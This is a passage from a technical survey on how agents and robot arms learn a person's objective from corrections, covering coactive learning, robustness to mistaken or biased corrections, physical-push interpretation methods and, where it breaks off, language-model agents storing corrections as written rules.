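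The difference matters a great deal to the algorithms described so far. Let $\Delta$ again be the corrected option minus the agent's own, and $c$ the agent's estimate of the objective. As shown earlier, any correction that improves on the agent's choice, however slightly, guarantees that

$$(\theta_\star - c)^\top \Delta \geq 0,$$

so the agent keeps the true objective. If the correction isn't optimal, though, the regret bound limits the shortfall against what the person actually did, not against the best she could have done, as Cai and colleagues point out.

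If the correction makes things worse, the inequality may or may not hold. Suppose the correction leaves the owner 0.1 points worse off and the agent expected it to leave her 0.3 points worse off. The left-hand side is then $-0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2$, and the agent keeps the true objective. If the agent had expected a loss of 0.05, the left-hand side would be $-0.05$, and the agent would discard the true objective.

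### Learning from small improvements

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) studies people who improve on the agent's choice without finding the best one. Someone who clicks on the second and fourth results of a web search would probably have preferred those two at the top, but that ranking is unlikely to be the best possible.

They measure a correction by the fraction $\alpha$ of the possible improvement that it achieves. If the agent chose $x$, the person returned $\bar{x}$ and the best option was $x^\star$, then

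$$\theta_\star^\top(\bar{x} - x) \;\geq\; \alpha\,\theta_\star^\top(x^\star - x) - \xi.$$

The slack $\xi \geq 0$ covers corrections that achieve less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the best possible improvement. Suppose the best option is 0.24 points better than the agent's and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A correction that gains 0.12 points needs no slack, while one that loses 0.2 points needs a slack of 0.32.

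Their algorithm, the preference perceptron, keeps a weight vector $w$ that starts at zero. The agent picks the best option under $w$ and, after a correction, adds the difference $\bar{x} - x$ to $w$. The algorithm doesn't require the values of $\alpha$ or $\xi$.

In the earlier example, the robot can go over the laptop, (1, 0), or around it, (0.2, 0.9), where the numbers measure speed and clearance. The owner's weights are (0.6, 0.8) and the robot's are (0.8, 0), so it goes over the laptop. This time she pushes the arm only halfway, to the route (0.6, 0.45), which gains 0.12 of the possible 0.24 points under her weights. The robot adds the difference between the two routes, (−0.4, 0.45), to its weights, which become (0.4, 0.45). It now scores the route over the laptop at 0.40, the halfway route at 0.44 and the full detour at 0.49. Next time it will take the full detour, which is better than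 the route she showed it.

If $\theta_\star$ and all the options have length at most 1, the total loss after $T$ tasks, measured against the best options, is at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t + \frac{2\sqrt{T}}{\alpha}.$$

The proof compares the length of $w$ with $\theta_\star^\top w$. Each update adds a vector of length at most 2 whose inner product with $w$ is at most zero, so the length of $w$ after $T$ tasks is at most $2\sqrt{T}$. Each correction also increases $\theta_\star^\top w$ by exactly the points it gains for the person. Since $\theta_\star^\top w$ can't exceed the length of $w$, all the corrections together gain at most $2\sqrt{T}$ points. The person achieves a fraction $\alpha$ of the possible gain, apart from the slack, so dividing by $\alpha$ gives the bound. A harmful correction lowers $\theta_\star^\top w$, but later corrections can raise it again.

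Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that no algorithm can improve on a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ in general, but their worst case has as many attributes as tasks. When the number of attributes $d$ is fixed, the algorithm of Gupta and colleagues does better in the long run. It limits the total gain from the person's corrections to $12.75\sqrt{d}$, as long as no correction does harm. If every correction also achieves at least the fraction $\alpha$ of the possible gain, the total loss against the best options is at most $12.75\sqrt{d}/\alpha$. For 100 attributes and $\alpha = 0.5$, this limit is 255 points, which the perceptron's bound exceeds after about 4,000 tasks.

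Shivaswamy and Joachims measured how often real feedback is an improvement, using records of 16 students who had each answered ten questions with Google. They moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the list and compared the new ranking with the old one, using relevance judgements from five assessors. The new ranking was better for about 60% of the queries and worse for about 10%. Most of the others had not changed, because the student had clicked on nothing or only on the top result. Of the rankings that changed, about one in seven got worse. The feedback remained accurate when the students received deliberately reordered results.

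### The damage from one wrong correction

If an agent discards half of its candidates after every correction, a single wrong correction may eliminate the right candidate. Suppose the robot can bring the coffee through the living room or along the corridor. The owner's hidden weight for the living room is 0.3, and the robot knows only that it is between −1 and 1. The task reward $r$ for the living room varies with the time that route saves. Her score for the living room is $r + 0.3$, and her score for the corridor is always 0. The tolerance is 0.1.

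In the first task $r$ is 0.1. The robot correctly goes through the living room, but the owner is on the phone and waves it into the corridor. The robot concludes that her weight is below 0. In all later tasks $r$ is −0.1, so the living room is worth 0.2 to her, and she corrects the robot properly whenever it takes the corridor. The robot goes through the living room only if its estimate is above 0.1. The table compares the halving algorithm with the method of Cai and colleagues, which moves a guess and never discards anything.

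| Task | The owner's correction | Region under halving | Centre | Guess under the moving method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | −1 to 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 2 | Right | −0.5 to 0 | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| 3 | Right | −0.25 to 0 | −0.125 | 0.15 |
| 4 | Right | −0.125 to 0 | −0.063 | No correction needed |
| 5 | Right | −0.063 to 0 | −0.031 | No correction needed |

The centre gets closer to 0 but never passes it, so a robot that uses halving takes the corridor every time. Over a thousand such tasks, the owner loses 200 points because of one careless wave. With several attributes, the true objective may end up back inside the region when the agent draws a new ellipsoid, but this isn't guaranteed.

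The halving robot could detect a failed assumption by counting corrections. With one attribute and a tolerance of 0.1, it makes at most four mistakes if every correction is right, so a fifth correction proves that some assumption has failed. The robot could then start again from the full interval. With ten attributes, though, the proven limit is 1,065 mistakes, so the check would be of little use because it would take more than a thousand corrections to detect a failure.

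### Finding contradictions sooner

Oki and Sakaue's *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* gives a faster alarm for tasks with an exchange structure, in which the person chooses a fixed number of items and can swap one for another. If she picks coffee when she could have swapped it for tea, she must give coffee a higher weight. The agent records this as an arrow from coffee to tea. In an example modelled on one in the paper, she likes coffee best, then tea, then juice.

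| Day | Options | The owner takes | New arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coffee or tea | Coffee | Coffee → tea |
| 2 | Tea or juice | Juice, by mistake | Juice → tea |
| 3 | Coffee or tea | Coffee | None |
| 4 | Tea or juice | Tea | Tea → juice |

The arrows between tea and juice now form a cycle. No set of weights can rank tea both above and below juice, so at least one of the choices was wrong. The agent can't determine which, so it deletes all the arrows and starts again.

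The mistake on day 2 did no harm on day 3, because the choice between coffee and tea didn't depend on the wrong arrow. If the person's choice adds no new arrow, the agent had already picked the same option, even if some of its arrows are wrong, so it can lose points only when it learns a new arrow. Between two restarts, it learns new arrows on the order of $d \log d$ times, or about 33 times with ten items. Each restart requires at least one new error, so if the person makes a suboptimal choice in $C$ tasks, the regret is of order $(C+1)\,d\log d$. The agent doesn't need to know $C$.

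A cycle proves that the person made an error only if her weights are all different. If she likes tea and juice equally, she may take either without contradicting herself. A change of mind also produces a cycle. Even without a cycle, she may still have made an error. The mistake on day 2 would have stayed hidden if nobody had offered her tea or juice again. The method also treats all errors alike, so the agent has to start again whether the wrong choice lost her a whole point or a thousandth of one.

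### Outweighing a wrong correction

Methods that move a guess don't need to identify the wrong correction. In the table above, the wrong correction pushed the guess to −0.25, and two right ones then brought it up to 0.15. Cai and colleagues measure each error by how far the true objective lies on the wrong side of the cut, which was 0.3 in task 1. Let $E$ be the sum of these distances over all wrong corrections.

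With a step size of $\alpha$, a wrong answer of size $e$ can increase the squared distance between the guess and the true objective by up to $3\alpha e$. The agent has to undo this increase, but later corrections still point towards the true objective. In the guessing game, the total loss in rounds with correct answers is at most $8\sqrt{3}\,d + 6E$.

To get this guarantee, the agent must know an upper limit on $E$ before it starts, because a larger $E$ requires smaller steps. If it halves the two constants of the original method, it can handle any $E$ up to about $2.3d$. Beyond that, the method may never recover. Because its stretches are permanent, all its steps together cover only a limited distance. In the example with one attribute, the guess can move about 3.4 in total. If wrong corrections use up too much of this distance, the guess can't get back to 0.3, however often the owner corrects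 it properly.

Gupta and colleagues remove this weakness along with the permanent stretches. Their slabs determine when to undo a stretch but don't exclude any objective. The same change to the proof gives a total loss of at most $6.375\sqrt{d} + 3E$, and the agent doesn't need to know $E$. With 100 attributes and an $E$ of 10, the bound is about 94 points, compared with 1,446 for Cai and colleagues' method.

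### Doing as well as the person does

People often choose slightly badly without making anything that looks like an error. A driver may take a familiar route that is two minutes slower than the best one. Let $D$ be the total shortfall of the person's own choices, measured against the best options. Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization*, proved in November that an agent can keep its regret to the order of

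$$\sqrt{d} + d^{1/4}\sqrt{D}$$

without knowing $D$. If the person always chooses perfectly, $D$ is zero and only $\sqrt{d}$ remains.

This regret compares the agent with what the person did. If the driver takes the slow route and the navigation service had recommended it too, the regret for that trip is zero, although both missed the best route. If the service recommends a better route than the one she drives, the regret is negative. To compare the agent with the best options instead, we have to add $D$ itself.

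Suppose a person with 100 attributes chooses options that are 0.1 points below the best in each of 10,000 tasks, so $D$ is 1,000. Ignoring constant factors, the bound is $10 + 3.16 \times 31.6$, or about 110 points. The agent then does almost as well as she does, averaging about 0.01 points less per task. But it may fall short of the best options by about 1,110 points in total, of which 1,000 are her own shortfall.

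The square root of $D$ appeared in earlier bounds too. Sakaue and colleagues obtained a regret of order $d\log T + \sqrt{D\,d\log T}$ by running many copies of their algorithm with different step sizes. Sakaue (2026), in *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness*, achieved the same in March with a single copy, a variant of the perceptron that also keeps a matrix of past corrections. If no task can change the person's score by more than $B$, the regret $R$ satisfies

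$$R^2 \leq H\,(\lambda + BR + 2BD),$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant setting and $H$ grows like $d \log T$. When $D$ is large, $R$ can therefore grow only like $\sqrt{D}$.

The November result removes $\log T$ by undoing stretches, as Gupta and colleagues do. A setting $\varepsilon$ controls how strongly the agent reacts to feedback, and for a fixed $\varepsilon$ the regret is of order $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon + \varepsilon D$. The best setting depends on $D$, so the agent runs several copies with different values of $\varepsilon$ and combines their estimates. This takes more computation than the method from March.

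If the errors are random, the agent can even average them out. Sakaue also considers a related problem in which the agent guesses a number, such as how many seconds of delay a detour is worth, and the person says only whether the guess is too high or too low. If each answer is right with probability at least $(1+\kappa)/2$, whatever happened before, the expected total error is at most of order $\sqrt{d}/\kappa^2$, however many questions the agent asks. The bound is 4 times as large for someone who is right 75% of the time as for someone who is always right, and 100 times as large for someone who is right 55% of the time. The result requires the person to be more likely right than wrong on every question, so it doesn't cover someone who is usually right but reliably wrong about one kind of detour.

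### Errors that all lean the same way

None of these methods can correct an error the person makes consistently. Suppose the owner's weight for the living room is still 0.3, but the floor there always looks wet from her chair, so she corrects the robot as if her weight were −0.1. Whenever $r$ is between −0.3 and 0.1, she sends the robot along the corridor although the living room would be better for her.

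Her corrections never contradict one another, so the halving algorithm converges on −0.1 without exceeding its limit on mistakes, and a graph of her choices contains no cycle. The robust bounds still hold, but $C$, $D$ and possibly $E$ keep growing with the number of tasks. The robot does very well when measured against her own choices, because it has learned to reproduce her error. A person whose weight really was −0.1 would give exactly the same corrections, so the robot cannot distinguish her from that person, however many corrections it receives.

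The robot could distinguish them only with a model of how its owner's behaviour departs from what she wants. Every method of inverse reinforcement learning includes such a model, even if it is only the assumption that people choose optimally. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a person may depart from the standard models before the agent infers the wrong reward. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), their analysis shows that the assumption of optimal choice is not robust to any departure. A model in which people choose better options more often, but not always, is robust to a fair range of departures.

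Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a very mild error in the model of the person can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. The formula for random choice given earlier shows one way this can happen. If a person takes the worse of two options once in a thousand times and $\lambda$ is 1, the agent infers a difference of 6.9 points between them. If she takes it once in a million times, the agent infers 13.8. Her behaviour differs in about one choice per thousand, but the inferred difference doubles. These results concern an agent that observes a person's whole policy, so they don't directly measure the damage from a few biased corrections.

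The agent can also be wrong about what the person is trying to do. Some people only fix the task at hand, while others exaggerate a correction to teach the agent, for example by pushing the arm much further from the laptop than necessary. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that it is safer to assume the person is only fixing the task, because an agent that wrongly assumes this does better than one that wrongly assumes she is teaching. The agent may also misjudge which corrections were available to her, such as how far she could reach, and the effect of this mistake ranges from none to severe.

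*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) is more encouraging. It proves that arbitrarily small errors in the model of the person can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but also gives conditions under which the reward error is at most proportional to the model error. In experiments with several kinds of bias, the inferred reward consistently improved as the model came closer to the person's real behaviour.

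The wet-looking floor lowers the owner's apparent weight by 0.4, from the true 0.3 to −0.1. If the robot allows for a bias of 0.3, it infers 0.2, which is much closer to the truth. But if it allows for the full 0.4 when the owner sees the floor correctly, it infers 0.7, which is as far from the truth as −0.1 was. The robot therefore needs evidence about her eyesight or the floor that her corrections don't contain.

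## How robots interpret a physical correction

For a long time, robot arms learned nothing from being pushed. Most arms that work near people use impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring connected it to its planned path. It gives way when someone pushes it and returns to the path when they let go. If the arm is carrying a cup and its path leads over a laptop, the laptop's owner has to hold the arm aside until the cup has passed. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) that people usually push an arm because it is doing something wrong, so the push is evidence about what they want. To use this evidence, the robot needs a model of how a person with a given objective would push.

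### The noisily rational model

The usual model assumes that people tend to choose better corrections but don't always choose the best one. Let $V_\theta(c)$ be the value of correction $c$ to a person with objective $\theta$, minus the effort it takes her. The probability that she chooses it is then

$$P(c \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta V_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta V_\theta(c')}}.$$

The number $\beta$ is called the rationality parameter. At $\beta = 0$ the person pushes at random, and she picks the best correction more reliably as $\beta$ increases. This is the entropy-regularized model from earlier, with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. The robot uses this model and Bayes' rule to infer the objective from the push, raising the probability of every objective under which that push was likely.

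For example, the two coffee owners from the beginning both subtract 1 point for every second of the route. One also subtracts 2 points for every second above the laptop, and the other subtracts 2 points for every decimetre of height. The robot plans a 10-second route at a height of 4 decimetres, with 2 seconds above the laptop. Its owner can leave the robot alone, push it aside (12 seconds, none above the laptop, same height) or push it down to 2 decimetres. The table leaves out effort and uses $\beta = 1$.

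| Correction | Score for the laptop owner | Her probability | Score for the height owner | Her probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −14 | 10.7% | −18 | 1.8% |
| Push aside | −12 | 78.7% | −20 | 0.2% |
| Push down | −14 | 10.7% | −14 | 98.0% |

A push aside is about 324 times as likely to come from the laptop owner as from the other owner. If the robot considered both owners equally plausible before the push, it is now almost certain that it is working for the laptop owner. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same push is only about 1.5 times as likely to come from her, so the robot learns very little. The robot therefore learns more from a push when it believes its owner pushes carefully.

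### From a push to new weights

A real arm can't fill in such a table, because a person can push with any force in any direction, and the robot has to respond while her hand is still on it. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore made two simplifications. The robot keeps a single best estimate of the weights, and it treats the push as a rough sketch of the whole path the person wants. It responds to each push in four steps:

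1. It deforms its planned path in the direction of the push.
2. It adds up each attribute along the planned path and along the deformed one.
3. It shifts its weights in proportion to the differences.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights and follows that.

The deformation works much like pulling on an elastic band with fixed ends. In one version, used by Losey and colleagues, a path with three movable points responds to a push of 1 decimetre at the middle point by moving the other two half a decimetre each. If $\Phi(\xi_R)$ lists the attribute totals of the planned path and $\Phi(\xi_H)$ those of the deformed one, the new weights are

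$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\bigl(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. This is essentially the preference perceptron from the previous section, which the robot now applies during the task.

Suppose a path has three movable points, all 4 decimetres directly above the laptop. The two attributes are height and closeness to the laptop. Closeness is 2 directly above the laptop and falls by 1 for every decimetre to the side. The owner pushes the middle point 1 decimetre to the side, and her hand also presses it down by 0.4 decimetres.

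| Attribute | Total on the planned path | Total on the deformed path | Difference | New weight, starting from 0 with $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the laptop | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 1.5 + 1 + 1.5 = 4 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Height | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 3.8 + 3.6 + 3.8 = 11.2 | −0.8 | −0.08 |

Both weights are now negative, so the robot will avoid the laptop and also carry the cup lower, including across a bare table.

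The update follows from the noisily rational model. After an approximation, the log-probability of the deformed path is $\beta\,\theta^\top(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R))$ plus an effort term that doesn't depend on $\theta$. The robot also assumes that the true weights are probably near its current estimate $\hat\theta$, which subtracts $\lVert\theta - \hat\theta\rVert^2/(2\alpha)$. The sum is largest at $\theta = \hat\theta + \alpha\beta\,(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R))$. Bajcsy and colleagues in effect set $\beta$ to 1, and a smaller $\beta$ would shorten the step.

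The approximations seem to worsen performance only slightly. In a simulated task with a cup of coffee, Losey and colleagues compared the fast update with a slower method that tracked the probability of each possible objective. Normalized regret was 0.62 with the fast update and 0.55 with the slower method. They also tested a robot that kept the deformed path without learning any weights. In a task with a laptop, the learning robot avoided the laptop on its own after four pushes. The other robot needed more pushes because each one changed its path only locally.

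Ten people then corrected a real arm with seven joints as it carried a cup at a bad angle, carried it too high above a table, or carried it over a laptop. Each participant used both a robot that learned and one that used only impedance control. The learning robot required less force and less time, and it stayed closer to the desired path. On a seven-point scale, participants rated its understanding of their wishes at 5.1 and the other robot's at 1.7. They didn't find it more predictable, though, rating it 4.7 and the other robot 4.9, and one said that a hard push sometimes made it "fall into another mode". The researchers had shown everyone the desired path beforehand and scored the robot on the task in which people were correcting it. The study shows that a push can improve the rest of a movement, but the researchers didn't test whether the learned weights are right for a different table.

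### Learning about one attribute at a time

The owner in the example changed the height unintentionally. An arm moves in three dimensions and turns its gripper as it goes, so hardly any push affects only one attribute. Losey and colleagues therefore have the robot assume that the person intends each push to correct a single attribute. The robot finds the attribute that changed most and updates only its weight. In the example, closeness changed by 2 and height by 0.8, so the weights become −0.2 and 0, and the robot's height on a bare table stays the same.

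The comparison makes sense only if the attributes have comparable scales. If height were measured in centimetres, its total would have changed by 8, and the robot would have learned about height instead of the laptop. Losey and colleagues therefore scale all attributes to be equally sensitive. The rule still lets the person teach several attributes, because she can change a different one at each moment of the push.

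A simulated person wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull it towards herself. She had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps on average when it updated all the weights, and during 3.56 when it updated one at a time. Much of the extra effort went into undoing what she had taught it by accident. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two methods behaved identically.

The results with 12 real participants were more mixed. When the cup's angle and height were both wrong, updating one weight at a time gave more accurate final weights. When only the height was wrong, this method protected the angle, which was already right, but learned the height less accurately. With it, participants made fewer corrections that taught the robot the opposite of what they intended, and they felt less need to undo things. But they used about as much force and time with either method, and the paths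 the robot followed were about equally good. Participants knew which method the robot was using, so some may have adapted their pushes to it.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

Another weakness of updating a single estimate is that, after the push in the example, the robot has weights for the laptop and for height but no record of how much evidence supports either. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) describes a robot that learns to avoid both a laptop and a nearby table because its owner pushed it away from the laptop, though she may be happy for it to cross the table. A robot that tracks its uncertainty can be confident about the laptop and still unsure about the table.

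Their method is a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. The robot stores its estimate of the weights together with a matrix that describes the uncertainty. This is similar to the centre and matrix of the ellipsoid algorithm, except that the robot never rules out an objective completely. The fixed step size $\alpha$ gives way to a gain that depends on how uncertain the robot is and on how informative the situation is. For a single weight with variance $P$, the gain and the new variance are

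$$K = \frac{PH}{H^2P + N}, \qquad P' = (1 - KH)\,P,$$

where $N$ is the variance of the noise in the person's corrections and $H$ measures how much the attribute total of her preferred path would change if she cared slightly more about it.

If the path runs right past the laptop, $H$ might be 2. With $P$ and $N$ both equal to 1, the gain is 0.4 and the variance falls from 1 to 0.2. For a table at the edge of the scene, $H$ might be only 0.2. The variance then falls only to 0.96, which reflects that the robot has learned almost nothing about the table.

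The robot can use this knowledge while someone is still there to correct it. Losey and O'Malley have it choose the starting position or layout that will reduce its uncertainty most, which it can calculate before the person does anything. If the laptop is too far from the path, no small correction changes the distance attribute, so the robot can't learn from that layout. Once nobody is supervising it, the robot can act cautiously. It considers its best estimate and the objectives one standard deviation away in each direction, which makes five objectives for two attributes. Ideally it would pick the path whose worst score among the five is highest, but that path is difficult to find, so they used a simpler rule. The robot works out the best score it could achieve for each objective, then plans for the objective where that score is lowest. In their simulations, a robot that was unsure about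 the table kept off it.

Losey and O'Malley tested the learning method in 48 simulated layouts that differed in the robot's starting position and in where the laptop and the table stood. Contrary to the filter's assumptions, the simulated person moved only the worst point of the path towards where she wanted it. The filter still learned her weights faster than the fixed-step update did, and choosing the layouts helped most when the robot already had a good estimate of one of the two weights. Regret was added up over all 48 layouts, so the result covers tasks other than the one just corrected, unlike the user studies above. However, the test involved only two attributes and no real people.

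### Several pushes in one task

All these methods treat each push as separate evidence, which can mislead a robot when the person can't fix everything at once. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* studies the two arms carrying the grocery bag toward the wrong side of a table. The person can push only one arm at a time, so her first push inevitably squeezes or stretches the bag, and a later push has to restore its shape.

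Suppose, using invented numbers, that each arm she pushes adds 1 point for progress towards the right side. The bag is squeezed by 1 unit while only one arm has moved. A person who cares about the bag subtracts 2 points for each unit of squeezing.

| Situation | Progress | Squeeze | Score if she cares about the bag | Score if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's plan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
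| After she pushes one arm | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| After she pushes the other arm | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A robot will misread the first push if it judges each push by how much it improves on the situation just before. The first push makes things 1 point worse for a person who cares about the bag and 1 point better for a person who doesn't, so with $\beta = 1$ the robot treats it as $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as likely to come from the person who doesn't care. The second push is worth 3 points to the person who cares and 1 point to the person who doesn't, which exactly cancels the evidence from the first, so after two sensible corrections the robot is no closer to knowing whether the bag matters.

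The proposed method scores the whole sequence. For pushes $u_1, \dots, u_K$ that lead to paths $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_K$, it defines an auxiliary reward

$$D(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} a^{K-i}\, \theta^\top\Phi(\xi_i) \;-\; \rho \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert u_i \rVert^2.$$

The first sum includes both the intermediate and final paths, since people are reluctant to damage the groceries along the way, even if the final path is good. The number $a$, between 0 and 1, determines how much the earlier paths count, and $\rho$ determines how heavily effort is penalized. The robot then compares $D(\theta)$ with $D^\star(\theta)$, the highest value that any $K$ pushes could have achieved under the same objective. The probability of the sequence is approximately proportional to $e^{D(\theta) - D^\star(\theta)}$.

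In the example, this comparison favors a person who cares about the bag. Set $a$ to 1, ignore effort, and assume that a second push on the same arm would have brought progress to 3 and the squeeze to 2. For a person who cares about the bag, the observed pushes score −1 + 2 = 1, and no other pair does better. For someone who doesn't care, the same pushes score 1 + 2 = 3, but pushing the same arm twice would have scored 1 + 3 = 4, so that person would have had no reason to switch arms. The observed sequence is therefore $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely to come from the person who cares.

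The method takes a lot of computation because the robot has to search for the best possible sequence of pushes, including when to push and how hard, under every candidate objective. It does this before the task begins and stores the results so that it can update its beliefs immediately when the person pushes.

Nine people corrected two real robot arms with a grocery bag, five times each. The robot had to decide which of three candidate objectives the researchers had assigned to the participants.

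| How the robot interpreted the pushes | Correct objective |
|---|---|
| As a sequence | 82.2% (37 of 45) |
| From the final path only | 53.3% (24 of 45) |
| As independent events | 31.1% (14 of 45) |

The robot that treated pushes as independent did no better than guessing among the three candidate objectives, which would be right a third of the time. It sometimes favoured the right objective at first, then switched to a wrong one as it received more corrections. Results varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points for the sequence method. In an online study with 15 people and simulated robots, using only the final path worked about as well as the sequence method when there was one robot, because people could correct its path almost completely. With two robots, the accuracy of the final-path method dropped significantly. Interpreting pushes as a sequence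 therefore matters most when people can't produce the behaviour they want. Choosing among three given objectives is much easier than finding the weights from scratch.

### When the robot lacks the right attribute

Every method so far assumes that the person cares about something the robot can measure. If she cares about something else, the update still changes the weights, because almost any push alters some attribute the robot measures. Bobu and colleagues give the example of a robot that measures only the cup's distance to the table, while the person keeps turning the gripper to hold the cup upright. Each push also moves the cup slightly up or down. The robot interprets this as a preference about height, and its path starts to oscillate.

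Their solution is to estimate $\beta$ afresh for every correction. If none of the known attributes explains a push, the person will look irrational to the robot, and it should learn little from her. The robot measures this by asking whether she could have produced the same change in the known attributes with less effort. If her push is $u$, the smallest push with the same effect is $u^\star$ and a push has $k$ dimensions, the estimate is

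$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\rho\,\bigl(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^\star\rVert^2\bigr)}.$$

For example, suppose the robot knows only about height, with $k = 2$ and $\rho = 1$. If she pushes 1 unit down and 0.5 to the side, the squared length of the push is 1.25. Pushing straight down would have changed the height by the same amount with a squared length of 1, so $\hat\beta$ is 4. If she pushes 1 unit down and 3 to the side, the squared length is 10 and $\hat\beta$ is only 0.11. That would be a very inefficient way to lower the cup, so she was probably trying to do something else.

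The robot converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability $w$ that a known attribute explains the push and multiplies its usual update to the weights by $w$, so the weights hardly change when $w$ is close to 0. To calibrate this conversion, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from 12 people whose intentions they knew. They then calculated $\hat\beta$ with and without the relevant attribute, and the values were significantly higher when the robot had it.

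Another 12 people took part in the main study. The arm carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and the robot either had the relevant attribute or lacked it. When it had the attribute, estimating $\beta$ made no significant difference. When it lacked the attribute, estimating $\beta$ lowered its regret and made its weights change less. Participants also reported less unintended learning with this method. They didn't think the robot understood them or completed the task any better, which is unsurprising because a robot that disregards a push it can't explain avoids learning the wrong thing but still repeats its original mistake.

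Sometimes a known attribute explains a push by coincidence. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies, a distance the robot couldn't measure. From one starting position, the estimated $\beta$ was correctly low. From another, some people's routes also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Acting on that inference would have worked as long as the laptop and the person were on the same side of the table. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence, because other people's routes had not avoided the laptop. As in other identifiability problems, the robot needs varied evidence to separate the explanations. A robot with many attributes needs even more evidence, since some combination of them will fit almost any single push.

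$\hat\beta$ can be low even when no attribute is missing, because the robot may measure an attribute differently from the person. When people showed the arm how to keep a cup close to the table, they lowered the cup gradually. The robot added up the height at every point of the path, so by its measure the best route dropped straight to the table and stayed there. A single demonstration therefore looked careless, although the robot learned the right objective from all 12 together. *Asking Smarter Questions* reports a similar problem with a kitchen robot that had to keep clear of a stove. The robot measured the distance to the centre of the stove, so its gripper could pass close to the edge and still count as far away. Bobu and colleagues' method also can't distinguish a missing attribute from a wrong model of how people push.

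### Finding out what is missing

A robot that notices a push it can't explain can ask the person to teach it a new attribute, as in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*. But Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the robot may already have the attribute and not recognize it in a new setting. For example, a robot that learned to avoid the region around a laptop may not know that the region moves with the laptop. If someone moves the laptop and then pushes the arm away from its new position, the robot can't explain the push. If it learns a new attribute every time this happens, it will accumulate duplicates, which make it more likely that some attribute will explain a push by coincidence.

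Their method checks for this before it asks the person anything:

1. The robot works out how far the object has moved since training.
2. It shifts both the planned path and the corrected path back by that distance, as if the object had never moved.
3. For each attribute, it calculates whether the push would have been an efficient way to change that attribute there, using the same estimate of $\beta$.
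4. If an attribute now explains the push, the robot moves it to the object's new position and updates its weight as usual.
5. If none does, the robot asks the person for data about a new attribute.

In one simulation, a robot had learned one attribute around a laptop and another around a vase. After the laptop moved, both attributes were zero along the planned and corrected paths, so neither could explain the correction. When both paths were shifted back to the laptop's old position, the total for the laptop attribute fell from 20.13 on the planned path to 18.6 on the corrected one, while the vase attribute stayed at zero. The robot concluded that the laptop attribute should move with the laptop. It could then avoid the laptop in its new position and no longer had to avoid the old position, which was now empty.

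This method addresses generalization directly, because the robot can use one push in a new layout to work out which object an earlier lesson was about. The evidence is thin because the researchers applied the corrections with a cursor to a simulated arm, in a scene with two objects, and ran no user study. The method also assumes that each push concerns one attribute. If the robot doesn't know which object has moved, it has to try the possible displacements one by one.

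### Corrections to robots in 2025 and 2026

These methods date from 2017 to 2023, and most recent work on correcting robots builds on them. To rule out some explanations for a push, much of that work also uses other evidence, such as the spoken remarks in *Masked IRL* and the edits to the environment that Ngui and colleagues treat as corrections.

Tests on tasks other than the corrected one have also become more realistic. The clearest example is the *OopsieRecover* experiment, in which the learned penalties carried over to new kitchens. This goes further than the user studies of 2017 to 2021, which scored robots on the task that people were correcting. But the experiment took place in simulation, and the person had to describe each fault in words, so it doesn't show how well a robot would generalize from pushes alone.

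Rare situations remain hard to learn about from any form of feedback. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot learned from comparisons between stored paths in a kitchen with a cat and a stove. Few of these paths avoided both, so the robot rarely got a comparison that could teach it how to balance the two. After ten comparisons, the researchers ran the highest-ranked test paths on a real arm.

Many current robots also learn a policy directly, without a short list of weights, which makes corrections harder to remove. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) studies how to remove one user's corrections from a neural network that learns while it works. In one of its simulated tasks, a robot carries an object through a gap in a wall. One user prefers the low gap, another prefers the high one, and a third wants the object put down just outside the goal, so a robot that follows the third user fails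 the task. In the update rule of Bajcsy and colleagues, each push adds one term to the weights, so the robot could subtract a user's terms, although the other users might have pushed differently if it had never learned from her. A neural network doesn't store corrections as separate terms, so the robot can't remove them this way.

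## Storing corrections as written rules

A language-model agent can keep its corrections separate by writing them down. Nobody has to retrain its neural network. The agent stores a note about each correction and later adds the note to its prompt, the text that the model reads before it acts. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, give the example of a programmer who complains that a coding agent has left debug files behind again and tells it to clean them up before stopping. To benefit from this complaint next week, the agent has to complete four steps:

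1. Extract a rule from the complaint, such as "delete temporary files before finishing".
2. Store the rule where it will survive the end of the session.
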